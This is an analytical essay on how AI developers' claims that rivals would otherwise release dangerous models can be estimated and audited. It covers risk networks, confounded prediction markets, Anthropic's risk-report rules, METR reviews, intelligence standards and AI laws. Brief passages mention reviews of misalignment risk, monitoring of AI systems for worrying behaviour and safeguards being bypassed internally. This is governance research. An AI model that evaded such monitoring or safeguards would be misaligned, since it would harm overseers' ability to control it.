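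A risk model breaks the judgement into smaller ones. Touzet and colleagues say that setting out the steps that lead from a danger to a harm has to go together with estimating the likelihood and severity of each. They point out that an AI model's scores on tests of ability are only inputs, because the harm also depends on who attacks, whom they attack and how. A company therefore learns little about *R* from finding that a rival's model scores as well as its own.

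Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found that many of the thresholds proposed for AI hacking risk were only weakly connected to evidence. They recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events with a table for each event showing how its probability depends on the events before it. Their case study breaks the risk of AI-assisted phishing (tricking people with fake messages) into measurable variables. When new evidence about one variable arrives, the analyst updates that part and the network recalculates the rest.

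A simple network for *q* has two steps. Suppose the rival is 70 per cent likely to have a comparable model ready by June, whatever the company does. If it has one, it is 60 per cent likely to release it when the company has released its own, and 75 per cent likely when the company has held back. Then *q* is 0.7 × (0.75 − 0.60), or 10.5 per cent. News that the rival has finished training might raise the 70 per cent to 95, which would raise *q* to about 14 per cent. Even certainty that the rival is ready would raise it only to 15. Here *q* depends much more on the gap between 60 and 75 per cent, which is about the rival's motives and remains a guess, than on the rival's abilities, although news about abilities gets most of the attention.

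### What "if" leaves out

An analyst might also use a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. In a conditional market, people could bet on whether the company's rival will release a model within six months if the company pauses. If the company doesn't pause, everyone gets their money back. A second market would cover the same event if the company carries on. The difference between the two prices often isn't *q*, though it appears to be.

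A market can correctly forecast what will happen if a company pauses without showing what the pause would cause. Similarly, if many people are carrying umbrellas, it will probably rain, but the umbrellas don't cause the rain. Suppose that companies pause mainly after frightening accidents, as OpenAI did twice in 2026, and that accidents also make rivals more cautious. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 200 equally likely futures.

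| | Company pauses | Rival releases after a pause | Rival releases without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident (100 futures) | 80 | 24 of 80 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| No accident (100 futures) | 10 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| All 200 futures | 90 | 32 of 90 (36%) | 78 of 110 (71%) |

The rival releases its model 30 per cent of the time after an accident and 80 per cent of the time without one, whether or not the company pauses. The pause therefore has no effect on the rival, and the true *q* is zero. But well-informed traders would price the two contracts at 36 and 71 per cent, and a campaigner for pauses who subtracted them could conclude, wrongly but in good faith, that pausing makes the rival 35 percentage points less likely to release.

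The error can also favour deployment. A company might hold back mostly when its own model is disappointing and a rival is about to overtake it. Rivals would then often release models soon after the company held back, and its restraint would appear to have caused the releases. Experts can make the same mistake if the analyst asks them what they expect to see "if the company pauses".

One remedy is to ask separately about each set of circumstances, as in the first two rows of the table. This works only if the analyst knows every circumstance that affects both the company and its rival. Another remedy is to make the change independently of the circumstances, as Lee, Merrill and Karger did by altering a saved copy of their simulated game themselves.

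A company could do something similar with minor products by tossing a coin to decide whether to release each one now or six weeks later, and recording how soon its rivals respond. It would need dozens of releases to learn much, and a rival that doesn't respond to a six-week delay might still exploit a year-long one. But the results would be direct evidence about *q* and *A*, which no AI company has published.

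A company is unlikely to decide a major release by coin flip. The analyst can instead ask forecasters to suppose that the company pauses for a reason unrelated to its rivals or its own model. That is the right question, but a market can't settle bets on it unless such a pause happens. A company with billions at stake could also afford to buy enough contracts to push a thinly traded price in its favour. Nobody collects winnings after a catastrophe that kills everyone, so traders have no financial reason to price that risk correctly. Markets are therefore better suited to forecasting a rival's release date than to estimating *D* or *R*.

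## How can such estimates be audited?

An auditor can check how a company reached its estimate and whether the testable parts turned out to be right, but can't observe what would have happened if the company had chosen differently.

Many of the inputs are facts that an auditor can check. If a company wrote that a rival's model was as dangerous as its own, an auditor can ask who tested the rival's model, when, and whether its safeguards were on. An auditor can also look for inputs the company left out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an omission that Anthropic found itself. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", although contractors were using its models there without the filters. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low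 to low. The correction went against the company's interest, which is a good sign, because motivated errors tend to favor the company.

Dated drafts, emails and board papers show whether the estimate came before or after the decision and which options the directors saw. If the papers compare only a full release and no release, an auditor can notice, without forecasting anything, that a release to vetted users is missing.

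Anyone can compare a company's public statements over time, as Zinner did with the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. A company that noticed its own acceleration late should be even less confident about the pace of its rivals, whose work it mostly can't see.

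Forecasts about rivals are especially useful because they come due. Suppose a company says on ten occasions that a rival is 80 per cent likely to release a comparable model within six months. If the rival does so seven times, the record is consistent with good forecasting. If it does so only four times, the forecasts were probably biased, because a forecaster whose 80 per cents were accurate would do that badly less than one time in a hundred. (This assumes that the ten outcomes are independent. If a single delayed model explains several of the misses, the evidence is weaker.)

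However, auditors can check only the forecasts for the choice the company actually made. If the company goes ahead every time, an auditor learns how often the rival acts after a release, but not how often it would have acted after a pause. The harm of holding back depends on the difference between these two rates, so a company that always goes ahead could build up an excellent forecasting record without testing the number its defence relies on. Real pauses, such as Anthropic's delay of its next training run, are therefore valuable evidence, provided the company writes down beforehand what it expects its rivals to do.

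### Anthropic's rules

Among the companies whose policies mention competitors, Anthropic has the most detailed procedure for checking the argument. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it. Stricter rules apply if Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own share of that risk is relatively low. Anthropic must then cover four more things:

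- how its current and future models, and their safeguards, compare with those of relevant competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its models or building more capable ones
- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report, in addition to the two executives. The Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors.

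Trustees who own no shares have less reason to want a release, and a published comparison gives outsiders something to dispute. But the four items, which deal with how much worse a competitor is, don't require Anthropic to make the most important estimate: whether the competitor would act only because Anthropic held back. They also don't require Anthropic to estimate the acceleration effect or compare the release with other options, such as a short pause.

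The rule also applies less often than it might seem to. In its February report, Anthropic defined absolute risk as the risk if every developer had models and practices similar to its own. But people who argue that "someone worse will" do it usually believe that other developers are less careful. If one reckless company made AI very dangerous while Anthropic's models stayed fairly safe, absolute risk as defined could still be low, and the four items would remain optional. So far Anthropic has rated its main risks as low or very low, and the rule hasn't forced it to publish a comparison.

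Outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review of any report, but Mowshowitz notes that it didn't request one for the August report. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Together they see every section almost unredacted, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including on whether its redactions were justified.

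These terms are good but have two weaknesses. Reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board does, so their comments can arrive after the decision. Anthropic also chooses reviewers for their experience in testing AI for dangerous abilities, which doesn't qualify them to judge what a company in Beijing would do if Anthropic paused.

### After the threshold

Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. Under its policy, Anthropic then plans to fund ambitious research into protecting its systems against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It plans to assess systematically how its models tend to behave, and to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than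 the outsiders it pays to look for them.

Anthropic had already achieved the last of these, at least for its biological weapons filters. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates this to 6 October, almost three months early. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, these evaluators will come from several organisations and check figures such as the share of Anthropic's AI research done by AI. On 30 November Anthropic delayed its next training run and paused new releases. Under the policy, crossing the threshold doesn't by itself require a pause unless one of the promises about competitors applies.

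It is unclear whether the announcement makes outside review compulsory. Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of the progress it expects from future models, but the rule on outside review applies to reports covering a model that has crossed it. So Anthropic could say that it has met the threshold but still has no "highly capable" model. The policy lists externally reviewed risk reports among the plans for this point, but according to a footnote, that list is an overview that adds no separate commitments. In its filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications". The next risk report, due by February 2027, should show how Anthropic interprets the rule.

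Zinner points out that the filing also does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. If Anthropic put these forecasts in writing, an auditor could score them within a year or so.

### What METR found

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has done much of the outside review so far. In its February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few participants and too few possible answers to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research well before it could automate it fully.

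METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, supported that conclusion. It said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR assessed the argument separately from its conclusion, which is a useful precedent for counterfactual estimates, where a reviewer has only the argument to assess.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the same subject in the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

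Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite and included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out this difference. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. By that figure, the public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative, especially since two was the threshold.

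On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For eleven weeks, Anthropic had given METR internal training data, test scores for unreleased models, and time with its researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though they said that 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence "could accelerate other AI developers".

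Anthropic may well be right, since a detailed account of what speeds up its research would help its competitors. But a company could use the same reason to withhold almost anything about its work. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's findings harder to check. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and say whether its conclusions depended on that evidence. A second organisation could help by examining the same evidence and publishing its own verdict. Anthropic could also release the redacted passages after two years, when its rivals would probably learn little from them.

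Anthropic had the right to veto the entire review of the section on misaligned AI in its August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic removed nothing, but they call their work "relatively lightweight" because they saw only the internal report. Even an unused veto makes published reviews less informative, because readers can't tell whether the company blocked others.

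Nobody with access to Anthropic's internal evidence has published a review of its argument about competitors, which is that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. METR examined the reports' sections on automated research and misaligned AI, but not the discussion of acceleration and Anthropic's own benefits. Mowshowitz has criticised that discussion using only the published text. Williams and colleagues analysed the rules in companies' policies, not an estimate made under them. The embedded evaluators could review the argument if Anthropic let them read what its executives predicted about OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers before each major decision.

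### When governments make the claim

American intelligence agencies have had rules for judgements of this kind since 2007. Congress had demanded better standards after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the agencies' mistaken conclusion in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier judgements. The directive also assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely" (55 to 80 per cent) and "almost certain" (95 to 99 per cent).

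Analysts must also distinguish how likely something is from how confident they are in that judgement. They can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but an estimate of 50 per cent that China would match an American pause might be little more than a guess.

Under these rules, an analyst couldn't write "the Chinese won't pause". The analyst might instead write "China is very likely to keep training its most capable models during a six-month American pause", where "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. The analyst would state a level of confidence in a separate sentence and discuss evidence for the opposite view, such as the warnings in *Qiushi*. But the directive applies to intelligence analysts, so Scott Bessent didn't have to follow it.

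Forecasts can be scored when they are worded clearly. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. The analysts' probabilities matched events well, and they erred mainly by being underconfident. This is encouraging, but the analysts were writing privately for officials, and ministers defending a policy in public have much more reason to sound certain.

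Bringing in outsiders can also make an estimate worse. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let three panels of outside experts study the agency's secret evidence on Soviet forces and write competing estimates. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the best-known panel, usually called Team B, which assessed Soviet aims. The organisers deliberately chose members who took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the CIA did.

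Some of Team B's criticism was fair. It said the CIA's analysts counted weapons but paid too little attention to why Soviet leaders wanted them, and too readily assumed that those leaders thought like Americans. But Team B's own forecasts were too high. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the real number was about 235. Team B also found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a way of detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might already have done so without anyone noticing. If a lack of evidence can also support the threat, the CIA's failure to find evidence could not have counted against it.

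A Senate committee complained in 1978 that Team B represented only one segment of opinion. In 1989 an internal review found that the CIA's own major estimates from 1974 to 1986 had all overstated how fast Soviet strategic forces would modernise. Team B had therefore pushed the CIA further towards overestimation, and Bush had appointed no panel of people who thought the CIA was too pessimistic.

### What the law requires

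Several of the new AI laws build on companies' voluntary safety policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Those laws therefore mostly require the largest developers to have such policies and follow them. The details for New York come from The Paypers, a news site, and those for Illinois from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; report serious incidents within 15 days |
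| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents |

None of these duties requires a developer to show that a rival would act in its place. California comes closest to setting a baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. This is a pre-AI baseline, because a developer can point to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot.

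California also forbids developers to make seriously misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their own models, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The rule may not cover a company that exaggerates how dangerous its competitor is, even though the "someone worse will" argument is largely a claim about the competitor. Share buyers are better protected because they can sue over false statements in a prospectus. Anthropic may have this liability in mind when it writes about its threshold for investors.

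Anthropic's rules on competitors aren't part of its legal duties. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* explains that the company uses a separate document to comply with SB 53 and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The board could therefore remove the requirement for the Trust's approval without the Trust's consent, though it would have to consult the Trust first.

Under the EU's code of practice, developers explain more of their reasoning. Most leading Western developers have signed the code, though Meta refused. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to tell the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. A developer whose justification relied on a rival's imminent release would presumably have to say so, and the AI Office could then check whether the release happened. But developers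 don't have to publish everything they report, and the code doesn't set a standard of proof for claims about rivals.

The Illinois audits could become the most useful of these measures, depending on what the auditors examine. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a vague exception for when competitors are reckless will pass easily. In a November essay, Amodei proposed that American legislation require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. He also called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". An auditor could usefully start by examining the evidence for that claim.

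### Proposals and their costs

The company could register its claim before deciding whether to deploy. It would write down what it expects each rival to do in each case, then deposit the document with an auditor. This would take a few days and wouldn't reveal anything to competitors.

Medical research offers some evidence that registration works. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed around then, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

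Somebody also has to compare the results with what was registered. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) found that 58 of 67 trials in leading medical journals had misreported their outcomes. Registration has a further weakness for AI companies, because nobody can check the forecasts for the option they didn't choose against actual results.

An opposing team would cost more, perhaps a few weeks of several specialists' time. Team B shows that whoever chooses the members can largely determine the conclusion. A company could reduce this problem by appointing two teams, one to argue that its estimate of the harm from holding back is too high and the other to argue that it is too low. It could also base part of both teams' pay on the accuracy of their forecasts. Anthropic's August risk report shows that the company already has Claude review part of its case. Mowshowitz found that Claude raised at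 least one of his concerns. Such a review is quick and cheap, but Claude is hardly independent of Anthropic, which trains it.

Shared testing would replace each company's guesses about its rivals with a common measurement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. Such testing takes a lot of staff time, and each company has to trust the evaluator with its secrets. The bigger problem is that companies can decline. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer took part, though they are among the companies people usually mean by "someone worse". Governments can test a rival's released model without its help, as Britain and America did with Kimi K3, but these tests don't measure how well the rival prevents accidents in its laboratory.

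Approvals could also have expiry dates. A decision that relied on a rival being close behind might lapse after four months, or as soon as the rival postponed its launch, unless the company made a new case. Under such a rule, the leaders of the Manhattan Project would have needed a fresh justification at the end of 1944. The main burden would be repeated paperwork, and renewal could become a formality. Expiry also works only for decisions that a company can still reverse. It can stop a training run or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall published weights.

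All these measures apply to one company at a time, so they can't stop many small increases in risk from adding up to a large one. A regulator could do so by tracking the total. In the earlier example of ten releases that each raised the risk by 20 per cent, a limit of twice the original risk would have blocked the fourth. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to combine assessments of individual companies into public assessments of the risk that the industry as a whole will lose control of AI, which a regulator could build on.

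This would be the most expensive proposal, in staff and in delayed products, and the measurements would be rough. METR could not determine the pace of progress at one cooperating company, and the total risk is much harder to estimate. An American regulator couldn't stop a Chinese developer, so the argument about China would remain. The regulator would also have to decide which companies could use the remaining allowance. Approving releases in the order they arrived would give every developer a new reason to hurry.
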